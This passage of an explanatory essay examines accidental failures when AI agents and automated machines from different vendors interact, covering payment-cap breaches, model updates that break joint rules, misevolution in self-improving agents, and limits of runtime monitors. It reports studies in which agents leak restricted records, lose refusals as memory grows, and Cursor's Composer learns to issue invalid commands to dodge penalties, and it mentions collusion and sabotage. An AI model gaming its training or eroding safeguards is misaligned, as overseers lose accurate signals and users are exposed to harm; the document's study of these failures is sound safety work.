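| First agent | $15 | $15 |
| Second agent | $20 | $35 |
| Third agent | $5 | $40 |
| Billing agent | $10 | $50 |
| Service recovery agent | $15 | $65 |

Each payment was $20 or less, but the total was $25 over the cap. If all five agents had paid $20, the total would have been $100.

Any two agents can pay at most $40 between them, so testing them in pairs would never exceed the $40 cap. Exceeding it takes at least three agents, as with the charging robots. The company could guarantee the cap by limiting each of the five agents to $8. But in this simulation, a payment makes customers more satisfied only if it reaches a threshold of $10 to $15, depending on the complaint, so that limit would make the agents safe but nearly useless, the same dilemma as with the airlock doors.

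Ma and colleagues ran the simulation 60 times with ten models from six vendors. In 47 runs (78%), the agents broke the cap through payments that were each within the $20 limit. Every model did this at least twice in its six runs, and five models did it every time. It happened somewhat more often under strong pressure to meet performance targets (26 of 30 runs) than under mild pressure (21 of 30).

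These rates are a poor guide to how often this happens at real companies, because the researchers designed the situation to bring out the problem. The cap appeared only in a handbook that agents had to search for, and no software enforced it. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, while the target for a whole case was typically six to ten minutes. A separate program played the customer, with instructions to seek money from several agents and keep quiet about earlier payments. A real customer might do that too, but it means the failures involved some exploitation.

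It is also debatable whether each agent met its specification. They all did if the specification is only the $20 limit, but if it includes the handbook, an agent that pays a customer who has already received $40 breaks the rules by itself. In the example, the billing agent had looked up the total before it paid. Across the 48 runs in which the total exceeded $40, the agent whose payment took it over that amount could already see the earlier total in about two thirds of cases, but only six had searched the policy and only one mentioned the cap. Ma and colleagues count even payments made by agents that could see the earlier total as interaction failures, because the harm depends on what the other agents had paid. That is defensible, but the cases in which an agent had never seen the cap are clearer examples.

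Ma and colleagues then had other AI agents diagnose the failure and repair the system. In 20 new runs, the total never exceeded $40. For this sort of problem they recommend a shared running total, which does the same job as the lock in the airlock. But they tested the repair with only one model, and an audit reported other possible problems in nine of the new runs.

#### How a maybe became a yes

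In another of their simulations, the meaning of a message changes as it passes from agent to agent. A finance manager says informally that an 18% discount seems reasonable, but nobody has asked the committee that approves discounts. Several agents in turn write a summary, update the sales database, prepare a forecast and draft an email to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out the manager's uncertainty. The database then allowed only four values for a discount's status, and none meant "one person is inclined to agree". In 38 of 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

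Adding more fields to the database didn't help. With extra fields for the approver, 12 of 30 runs ended in a false email, compared with 9 of 30 without them. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Ma and colleagues suggest that later agents may have treated a filled-in approval field as evidence that somebody had approved the discount.

A third simulation supports the Salesforce finding about checking. An employee's assistant asked a specialist agent for help with a planning question, and the specialist could see confidential records that the employee could not. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a way to ask what the employee was allowed to see, but never did.

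None of these experiments tested agents from different vendors working together. In each run of the payments simulation, one model powered all the company's agents, while the simulated customer always ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The results therefore show only that the problem recurs across models from different vendors. The arithmetic of the cap would be the same whether the agents ran on one vendor's model or several.

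### Groups of identical agents

A problem specific to agents built on the same model is that they tend to make the same choice at the same time. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents that each had their own virtual computer and usually shared a message forum.

The groups did well when their members could work independently. Anthropic asked a group of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 pieces of open-source software. The group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. Half of the group's flaws were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Allowing for that, the two methods were about equally efficient, and they found mostly different flaws.

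Groups did much worse when their members had to build on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents write a computer game in 12 hours. Among the older models, a group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these changes made it into the game. Agents abandoned many of them after they conflicted with other agents' changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely editing other agents' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. The games were bad in every case, and assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference.

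Some of the conflicts arose because agents made the same choices. When 30 agents started at the same moment, 18 of them created branches (separate lines of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Requesting slots often is a reasonable strategy for one agent on a quiet system, but it fails when every agent does it.

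This seems to be the opposite of the game with the light, where models from different companies failed by choosing differently, but the tasks also differ. Alice and Bob need to make the same choice, while agents that name branches or share a queue need to make different ones. Agents from the same vendor are more likely to choose alike, which helps in the first kind of task but causes failures in the second. An integrator who picks vendors to avoid one of these problems may therefore make the other worse. A shared list of branch names or a timetable for the queue would keep similar agents from making the same choice, much as staggered settings would for data centres.

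Even identical agents do not always pool what they know. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had the same vendor and the same goal and could talk freely. Each group had to make a decision, such as whom to hire, in which the shared facts favored the wrong option and facts each known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

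(The Anthropic and Salesforce experiments also produced collusion, and Anthropic's produced sabotage, but those are deliberate acts and so fall outside accidental failure.)

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. That seems likely, and it means the figures for identical agents are a poor guide to a street or market where several companies' products interact.

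### How often agents from different companies meet

If few companies connect their agents to anyone else's, these failures are mostly a problem for the future. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, reports that organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. It adds that agents "are beginning to interact" across business units and organisations, and that some deal with unknown agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues expect much more of this as companies' suppliers and customers adopt agents too. The wording suggests that connections between companies' agents are still uncommon, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

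Anthropic similarly describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy", even though it has a commercial reason to present the field as further along. Agents already work well when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and result. They do worse as lasting peers with their own goals and nobody in charge, which is roughly the position of two companies' agents in a negotiation.

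Safety testing is at an early stage as well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 sets of safety tests published up to March 2026. Nine focused on interactions between agents, and only five of the 40 ran in containers or on live systems. The more realistic tests generally reported more unsafe behaviour than simpler tests of similar risks, so the simpler tests may make agents look safer than they are.

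But agents can meet without anyone connecting them on purpose. Hayler and colleagues note that programmers already use agents from several model providers together in coding tools such as Cursor. In one Anthropic experiment, based on behaviour the company had seen in real use, three agents, unaware of each other, were each instructed to rewrite the same program in a different language. Nobody had set up a channel between them, so they interacted through the program. A survey of companies that have deliberately linked their agents would not include an encounter like that, just as a list of companies with agreements between their robots would not have included the one at the crosswalk in West Hollywood.

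## What changes when the code is learned and keeps changing?

A joint test shows how particular versions of two machines behave together, and its results may be of little use once either machine changes. In the game with the light, GPT-5.2 usually removed the wall, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often. A partner tuned to the older model's caution would have predicted the newer model's behavior wrongly.

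Both models are learned code, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data and is stored as billions of numerical weights instead of written instructions. Programmers can read the changed lines in ordinary code and work out what they affect, but retraining can shift every weight a little, and nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours have changed.

### Four kinds of change

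A learned model may stay fixed after release. If a company downloads Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and runs it on its own computers, the weights stay the same until the company replaces them.

More often, the vendor replaces the model from time to time, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a named release every few months as the usual practice among providers of language models. What users type between releases does not change the weights. A chatbot that seems to learn is only keeping notes in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Fixed and occasionally replaced models together make up most of the market. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most generative AI in use does not update its weights as it works, and in October *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still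 described deployed language models as largely static.

A few systems update their weights from live use. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept or reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, can get new weights as often as every five hours. Strictly speaking, this is very fast replacement, because Cursor tests each version before releasing it. Learning from live use is rare among large language models but not elsewhere. Transformer points out that social media feeds already learn from their users continuously, and Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec has added continual learning to its factory vision software.

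Continual learning may spread. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) described it as still fairly far off for the most capable models. By November, Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had given a mid-sized open model graded answers and access to its own weights. The model edited its weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen.

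Finally, an agent can rewrite its own memory, tools or code while its model's weights stay fixed. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* writes down skills as it works, revises them during use and keeps a memory between sessions. Simple memory is now a common chatbot feature. Agents that rewrite their own skills can be bought or downloaded for free, but nobody seems to have counted how many companies use them.

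Composer and Hermes Agent are both self-modifying, meaning that parts that set their behaviour change during use without a person writing the change. The difference that matters to an integrator is that each Composer version stays fixed for a few hours, so somebody could test it. Two copies of Hermes Agent installed on the same day will have different memories within a week, and neither will have a version number that reflects this.

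### Why an improvement can break a joint rule

Machines that work together come to depend on each other's behaviour, including behaviour that no specification requires. When a vendor improves its machine, it tests how well that machine does its own job. Those tests can't show that another vendor's machine relied on something the old version did.

A system can depend on very small details of a model's behavior. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a model that always replies in a fixed data format until an upgrade slightly changes its style, and the program that reads the replies keeps crashing. Such details can differ even between successive models from one vendor. *TeamTR* (2026) notes that some installations of Qwen2.5 silently add a standard instruction at the start of a conversation, while installations of its successor may not, so replacing one with the other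 can change the conversation that the rest of a team sees.

Correcting one model's mistakes can also make a system's output worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes a program that captions photographs using three learned models, including one that detects objects and one that scores how plausible a sentence is. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, deleting a computer that wasn't there and raising the confidence of every real object to 100%. The caption got worse and now mentioned a person who wasn't in the picture, probably because the correction gave more weight to the glasses and the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

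Retraining the other models after each improvement doesn't always solve this. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the whole system worse even after the models that use its output have been retrained. They found cases of this in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. If retraining can fail inside one company's product, it is unlikely to work reliably across products from five companies.

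A model update can raise the average score and still introduce errors in cases the older version handled correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that grade search results, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1 but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the older version had got right. A vendor would reasonably release such a model, but a machine that depended on some of those cases would be worse off, and its owner might not know that anything had happened. *Recursive Governance* (2026) observes that a customer's own change procedures don't treat a vendor's release as an event, so they don't prompt a new check.

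### The airlock after an update

Suppose the airlock with the shared lock has worked for a year. Door 1 has always shut six seconds after opening. The integrator saw this in the logs and gave the lock a ten-second time limit. Door 1's controller is learned code that watches the doorway through a camera, and its vendor now has a better version.

1. The old version shut after six seconds and occasionally hit a slow trolley. The new one recognises trolleys and waits until they are clear.
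2. The vendor tests the new version on 10,000 recorded passages. It hits nothing, so the vendor releases it.
3. One afternoon a trolley takes twelve seconds to get through door 1. After ten seconds the lock treats door 1's controller as crashed and gives the token to door 2, where someone is waiting.
4. Door 2 opens, and for two seconds both doors are open.

Door 1 now does better on every test its vendor ran, and door 2 and the lock have not changed. The lock's designers assumed that door 1 would return the token within ten seconds. No contract guaranteed this, and the only evidence for it was a year of logs from a version of door 1 that no longer runs.

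The failure would also be slow to appear. If people use door 1 twenty times a day and one passage in 200 takes more than ten seconds, the time limit runs out about once every ten days. If someone wants to use door 2 on one in ten of those occasions, both doors open together about once every 100 days. By then, a vendor that releases monthly will have issued three more versions, and an investigator would naturally start with the latest one.

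### A shortcut that went out of date

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure produced in the laboratory, but there the improved program stayed the same and its surroundings changed.

The researchers started with a program that checks a user's permission before every protected action. Language models then repeatedly rewrote it to run more efficiently, and each accepted rewrite had to pass a full set of tests. One shortcut was to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the permission's version number changed. This was correct until, after four rounds, the researchers introduced a rule that let someone higher up withdraw a permission without changing its version number.

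After the neighbour changed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised took unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to leave permitted work undone instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did the slow original, which asked every time. The efficiency gains had come from an assumption about the neighbour, and no test could have failed until the neighbour changed.

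Many self-improving systems keep an archive of past programs and run the one with the best score. Zhang and colleagues found that in 22 of 48 further runs with GPT and Claude models, the system kept using an unsafe program because of its old score, although the archive contained a correct one. When they rescored the archived programs under the new rule, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the tests, but three of those programs still acted unsafely on a separate set of tests.

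Detecting the failure wasn't always enough to stop it either. Some systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even when the current program has failed too. In tests that started with 42 failed programs for each model, all the proposed replacements failed in 6 cases with GPT and 8 with Claude. All 14 cases stayed unsafe when the current program was kept, but became safe when the original was restored.

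Systems in the study that retested everything before running it ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by over 43%, not counting the cost of the tests. The study used models from five vendors, but each program ran alone, and the researchers made the outside change themselves. In practice, that change would probably come from another company's update.

### Two learners at one doorway

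In the airlock and in Zhang's experiment, only one side changed. When two learners share an environment, each learns partly from the other, so the problem each one faces keeps changing. Researchers call this co-adaptation.

Suppose two delivery robots from different vendors often meet at a narrow doorway. Each can go or wait. A robot scores 1 if it goes while the other waits, 0 if it waits, and −3 if both go and bump into each other. If the other robot goes with probability q, going scores on average

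(1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q,

so going is worthwhile only if q is below 25%. Every night, each robot looks at how often the other went that day. It raises its own chance of going by 10 percentage points if going was worthwhile, and otherwise lowers it by 10.

If both robots start with a 20% chance of going, going is worth 0.2 that day, so both move to 30%. The next day it is worth −0.2, so both move back to 20%, and they alternate indefinitely. The chance that both go switches between 4% and 9%, which averages about 1.3 bumps a day over 20 daily meetings. Each night, each robot adjusts correctly for how its partner behaved that day, but the partner makes the same adjustment and behaves differently the next morning.

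If robot A starts at 30% and robot B at 20%, the result is quite different.

| Day | A goes | B goes | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The robots have arrived at a safe convention, "A goes first", that nobody wrote down. Now A's vendor replaces A with a more cautious version that starts by always waiting. B always waits too, so both find that going would have been worthwhile. Both move to 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and the bumps begin. A more careful robot has made the doorway less safe. (Real robots would see slightly different records, and a chance difference would probably push them into one convention or the other eventually.)

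This seems to be the sort of failure that *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "partner overfitting", which it lists among the risks of agents that evolve together. The survey doesn't offer safeguards against it.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on agents that learn from each other in a closed loop. One agent wrote questions, a second learned by answering them, and the answers were used to train the first. Over 20 rounds, the harmfulness of the agents' replies to deliberate attacks rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. When agents only shared memories, their resistance to attacks declined more slowly but their truthfulness declined faster. Every agent ran on Qwen3-8B, so the experiment covered only one vendor's model.

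Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that a group of agents cannot keep improving itself in isolation and remain safe. Their central inequality doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that an isolated group can't gain information about human standards, but the group could still keep the information it already has. The claim that decline is inevitable depends on further assumptions about what the agents fail to sample in each round. The measured decline is real but modest, and resistance to attacks is only indirect evidence about accidents.

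### Safety lost during self-improvement

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They compared agents before and after changes to their weights, memory and workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). The table's figures for weights come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

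| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an agent that operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory of a coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow of a coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The improved workflow generated three answers and then ran a step to pick the best. That step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one, even though the workflow looked harmless.

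Changes in memory can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Each test used only ten queries, so the exact timing is uncertain, but a monthly inspection could easily miss a change like this.

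In the test of tools, agents did two similar tasks in a row, chosen so that a tool written for the first might be unsafe in the second. Across eight models, 65.5% of the runs ended unsafely. The test didn't include agents that wrote a new tool for each task, so the figure doesn't show how much of the danger came from reuse.

Agents can become less safe even when they learn only from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build memories from such tasks alone, then ran three sets of safety tests across seven models. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons. On one set of browser tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Padding GPT-4o's instructions to the same length without any memories gave 38%, so longer prompts did not cause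 the increase.

The most likely explanation is that the memories described how to finish a task but never when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests. Shao and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, telling the coding agent to treat memories as references and not as rules. The agent then refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but well below the original 99.4%.

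These are laboratory results. The clearest case from a commercial product is Cursor's Composer, which learned two unwanted behaviours during live training. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the training never penalised it for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring revealed the second behaviour and that they changed the scoring in both cases. Neither behaviour seems to have caused any harm, but both arose in a system whose vendor tested every version.

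Tests that a system writes for itself may be an even weaker safeguard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a self-improving system's tests can favour a successor that does worse on independent tests. It is still unclear how common such failures are.

None of these experiments let self-modifying agents from different vendors adapt to each other. Shao, Zhao and their colleagues used models from several companies but tested each agent alone. The closest evidence on mixed teams comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which compared six mixed teams with teams of identical models. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though most did better on the basic tasks. But at least two of the six used only Google's models, and no model changed during play.

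Most of the losses were also failures of a single machine, since an agent can carry out a harmful request alone. They matter here because the safety of another machine may have depended on the agent's refusal. An integrator might let one agent read customers' bank details because the agent that handles email refuses to send them outside the company. If the email agent's refusals fall by nearly half as its memory grows, that safeguard weakens without any new release.

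### Counting the versions

Five vendors that each release monthly make 60 changes a year. If each vendor's 12 releases can run alongside any release from the other vendors, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 combinations. Testing each combination for an hour would take about 28 years.

If every machine always ran its latest version, far fewer combinations would occur, with at most 60 new ones a year, or about one every six days. Even then, a two-week joint test would finish after the combination it tested had been replaced. But machines in the field seldom update together. If each may be one release behind, 32 combinations are possible at any moment.

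Contracts would reduce the work to 60 checks a year, one for each release. But a check of learned code is usually a sample of trials, not a proof, and finding rare faults takes large samples. The airlock's fault appears about once in 2,000 passages. To be 95% sure that a fault is rarer than that, a tester needs about 6,000 passages without one. At 20 passages a day, that takes 300 days, and a vendor that releases monthly will have replaced the door's software ten times by then. Simulation is much faster, but it would find this fault only if somebody had thought to include the lock's time limit.

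Self-modifying systems change more often. If one of the five vendors released every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, the 60 changes a year would become 1,800. When agents rewrite their own memory, a hundred copies of one product soon become a hundred different machines, and counting releases no longer makes sense. An integrator would have to approve limits on how the agents may change, or monitor them as they run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests measuring how far a system has drifted from the version that evaluators tested and retesting it once the drift passes a set limit, but concedes that nobody has fully developed such a method.

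## Can a monitor catch the failure in time?

To predict what a machine will do, an integrator could inspect its program text, its learned weights or its behaviour in use. Inspecting the text and weights before the machine starts work could in principle stop a dangerous version from ever running. In practice both kinds of inspection have serious limits, so integrators rely mostly on watching the machine's behaviour, which may reveal the danger too late.

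### Reading the program text

In a 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide from the text of every possible program whether that program behaves in a given way, unless the answer is the same for all programs. To see why, suppose someone had a procedure that could tell whether any door controller will ever open its door without the lock's token.

1. Take any program P. Write a controller that runs P and, if P ever finishes, opens the door without the token.
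2. This controller breaks the rule exactly if P finishes.
3. The procedure would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

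Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove particular programs safe, as with the repaired airlock. A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, which excludes some safe programs but never lets an unsafe one through. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly recommends that developers build AI systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. The hard cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the difficulty comes from programs constructed to cause it, not from typical ones.

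A time limit removes the obstacle in theory, because running a controller for an hour under the conditions in question shows whether it breaks the rule in its first hour. But Pérez-Acle also proved that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking can take about as long as a trial.

### Reading the weights

Learned weights are hard to check for a different reason, which is the number of possible inputs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from checking a network that turns one camera picture into one command, because such a network always finishes. But even a picture of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so nobody can try them all. Cleverer methods exist, but complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is still out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with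 Foundation Models* (2026).

Interpretability research, which studies what a model's weights compute, aims for partial answers. It might show that some part of door 1's network responds to trolleys. That would help someone decide what to test, but it wouldn't come close to showing that the door always shuts within ten seconds. A finding also applies only to the weights researchers examined, so they would have to check it again after each retraining.

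When an agent has only rewritten its memory, inspecting its weights would reveal nothing new. People can read its notes, but somebody would have to reread them after every revision and guess the effect. Even someone who completely understood door 1 could not tell from that alone whether both doors can be open together, because that also depends on door 2.

### Which rules a monitor can check

A run-time monitor is a separate program that follows a system's events as they happen. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes three possible verdicts: the rule is broken, the rule is satisfied for good, or the matter is still open. The monitor needs no access to code or weights, which is useful when vendors keep both secret.

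Some rules never produce a definite verdict, however long the monitor runs.

| Rule for the airlock | Can a monitor see it break? | Can a monitor confirm it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| The doors are never open together | Yes | No |
| This person eventually gets through | No | Yes |
| Everyone who presses a button eventually gets through | No | No |
| Everyone who presses a button gets through within two minutes | Yes | No |

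One instant with both doors open proves that the first rule has been broken, but a year without one doesn't prove that the rule will hold tomorrow. Pérez-Acle compares this kind of evidence to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. For the second rule, a monitor can confirm that a waiting person got through, but it can't prove that they never will, since someone who has waited an hour may still get through in the next minute.

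The third rule is the worst case because a monitor can never establish whether it has been broken or kept. Any wait may still end, and there may always be another person. An integrator who wants a monitor should therefore turn the third rule into the fourth by setting a deadline for the wait, as with the two doors that wait for each other's permission.

### A monitor for the airlock

Suppose each door's controller records when its door opens and shuts, and sends the records to a monitor. The monitor puts them in order of time and raises an alarm if one door opened before the other had shut. One afternoon the records look like this:

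| Time | Door 1's log | Door 2's log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00.0 | Opened | |
| 14:00:05.8 | | Opened |
| 14:00:06.0 | Shut | |
| 14:00:11.8 | | Shut |

If the clocks are right, both doors were open at the same time for 0.2 seconds. Each vendor's own log shows a door that opened for six seconds and shut normally. The broken rule becomes visible only when somebody combines the two logs on one clock.

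#### How a clock error hides or invents a violation

Suppose each clock can be up to 0.3 seconds fast or slow. The errors can go in opposite directions, so a comparison between the two logs can be off by up to 0.6 seconds. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (Koll and Abbas, 2026) states the general rule. If every clock is within ε of true time, a monitor cannot tell the order of two events on different machines whose recorded times differ by 2ε or less, so it has to treat them as possibly simultaneous.

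For the airlock, the table shows what four different pairs of records would prove if door 1 logs that it shut at 6.0 seconds.

| Door 2 logs "opened" at | Apparent result | What may really have happened | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | Both open for 0.8 s | Both open for 0.2 to 1.4 s | Broken |
| 5.8 s | Both open for 0.2 s | Anything from a gap of 0.4 s to both open for 0.8 s | Unknown |
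| 6.1 s | A gap of 0.1 s | Anything from a gap of 0.7 s to both open for 0.5 s | Unknown |
| 6.8 s | A gap of 0.8 s | A gap of 0.2 to 1.4 s | Not broken this time |

A monitor that trusted the clocks could therefore report a violation that never happened at 5.8 seconds, and overlook a real one at 6.1.

Better clocks would reduce the uncertainty, but the integrator can also change the airlock. If the lock waits 1.3 seconds after one door shuts before it gives the token to the other, the logged gap will be at least 0.7 seconds even with the worst clock errors. That is more than 0.6 seconds, so the monitor can always confirm that a normal passage followed the rule. In general, the pause has to be longer than 4ε, or 40 milliseconds if the clocks are within 10 milliseconds of true time. People would wait slightly longer so that somebody could check the rule, which seems worthwhile for an airlock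 but might not be for a trading system.

Koll and Abbas wrote a monitor that handles this uncertainty and ran it on artificial signals six seconds long. With a simple rule, it could check up to 57 machines within six seconds, fast enough to keep up with live signals. With rules about timing, it could check only 6 to 9. The time also depended heavily on what the machines did. With 63 machines, one set of signals took 0.2 seconds to check and another took 95 seconds. Other researchers have avoided the difficulty by assuming a central clock, as in *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025). That assumption is reasonable inside one building with one integrator, but not on a street.

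#### Late and missing reports

A simpler monitor might ignore the recorded times and use the order in which reports arrive. Message delays then cause the same two errors. Suppose door 2 really opens at 5.8 seconds and door 1 shuts at 6.0. If door 2's report takes 0.4 seconds to arrive and door 1's arrives at once, the monitor receives "door 1 shut" first and misses the violation. If door 1 instead shuts at 5.6 and only its report is delayed by 0.4 seconds, the monitor receives "door 2 open" first and raises a false alarm.

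Recorded times prevent these mistakes, but the monitor has to wait. When door 2 reports that it has opened, door 1's "shut" message may still be on its way, so the monitor can't yet tell whether both doors were open at once. If each controller confirms every 500 milliseconds that it has reported everything so far, and messages take up to 200 milliseconds, a definite verdict can take 700 milliseconds even with perfect clocks.

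Lost reports are harder to deal with. If the monitor receives no report from door 2, the door may have stayed shut, or it may have opened and the report may have been lost. The monitor receives the same messages in both cases, so if it must answer "broken" or "not broken" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for rules that depend on events at two or more machines, no monitor can always be right, always give a definite answer and always meet its deadline. A trustworthy monitor must therefore be able to answer "unknown". The proof assumes an adversary who suppresses messages, but the argument applies equally well to a bad network.

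They also show how to minimize such answers. Each machine numbers its reports, so the monitor can detect a missing report if number 7 arrives but number 6 doesn't. This doesn't reveal the loss of the last report, because no later number follows it, so each machine also regularly sends a short summary with the time and its latest report number. If the summaries stop, the monitor treats that machine's record as unavailable.

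In the tests, the summaries took up 24 of every 364 bytes that a machine sent. They are worth including, because a monitor without them gave a false all-clear in 25 of 72 checks. Detecting lost reports also depended on which machine numbered them. When an intermediate computer numbered the reports and was then destroyed along with some it hadn't passed on, the loss couldn't be detected from the remaining numbers.

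### Each machine complies and the system does not

Kekatos and colleagues tried their method on a surveillance swarm of four vehicles whose missions a language model planned. The swarm had three joint rules, including a cap on the whole group's emissions. It broke a joint rule nine times across runs that included one without faults, one with a lost report and one with a jammed vehicle.

| Monitor | False all-clears in nine violations |
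|---|---|
| A separate monitor on each vehicle | 9 |
| A central monitor that uses whatever reports arrive | 3 |
| A central monitor that also tracks missing reports | 0 |

The monitors on the individual vehicles failed every time because, in the researchers' words, "each node is compliant while the system is not". This directly shows the problem that arises when no monitor observes the vehicles' combined behavior, although the swarm was small and partly simulated, and one team controlled all four vehicles.

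Separate vendors start in the position of the first row. Each has a good monitor for its own product and no access to anyone else's records. Reid and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, warning that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. Vendors may have good reasons to keep their logs private, since logs can reveal customers' data and how a product works. But a joint monitor often needs very little. For the airlock it needs four kinds of event, with times and numbers, and none of door 1's camera pictures. (Who should hold such a joint log is a question of governance.)

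The monitor also needs a joint rule to compare the events with, and perhaps nobody has written one for a public street. Machines also come and go on a street. In another of Kekatos and colleagues' tests, each vehicle had to watch one sector, and a silent vehicle might either have left or have lost contact. A monitor that treated silence as departure gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated the silent vehicle as still present left 27 checks unresolved, even though the vehicle had left and its sector was uncovered. Both problems disappeared when vehicles reported their arrivals and departures as events, but delivery robots don't report when they enter or leave a crosswalk.

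### Why detection is not prevention

If an alarm sounds when both doors are open, the rule has already been broken. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that this is true of every "never" rule, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The alarm does not keep the corridor air out of the laboratory, but it may still limit the damage, and it alerts the vendors to something they need to fix.

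People are usually too slow to make up for a monitor's delay. At 4 miles per hour, the speed of the collision in West Hollywood, a taxi travels about 4 feet in the 700 milliseconds that the airlock's monitor can take to reach a verdict. If a remote supervisor then takes two seconds to react, the taxi travels another 12 feet. With groups of AI agents, the number of alarms a person can handle is also a limit. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they expect from such groups.

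One way for a monitor to stop a violation before it happens is to require machines to get permission first, as the doors do when they request the token from the lock. This works for doors and payments, which can wait half a second, but not for a taxi in the middle of a turn.

### Run-time assurance

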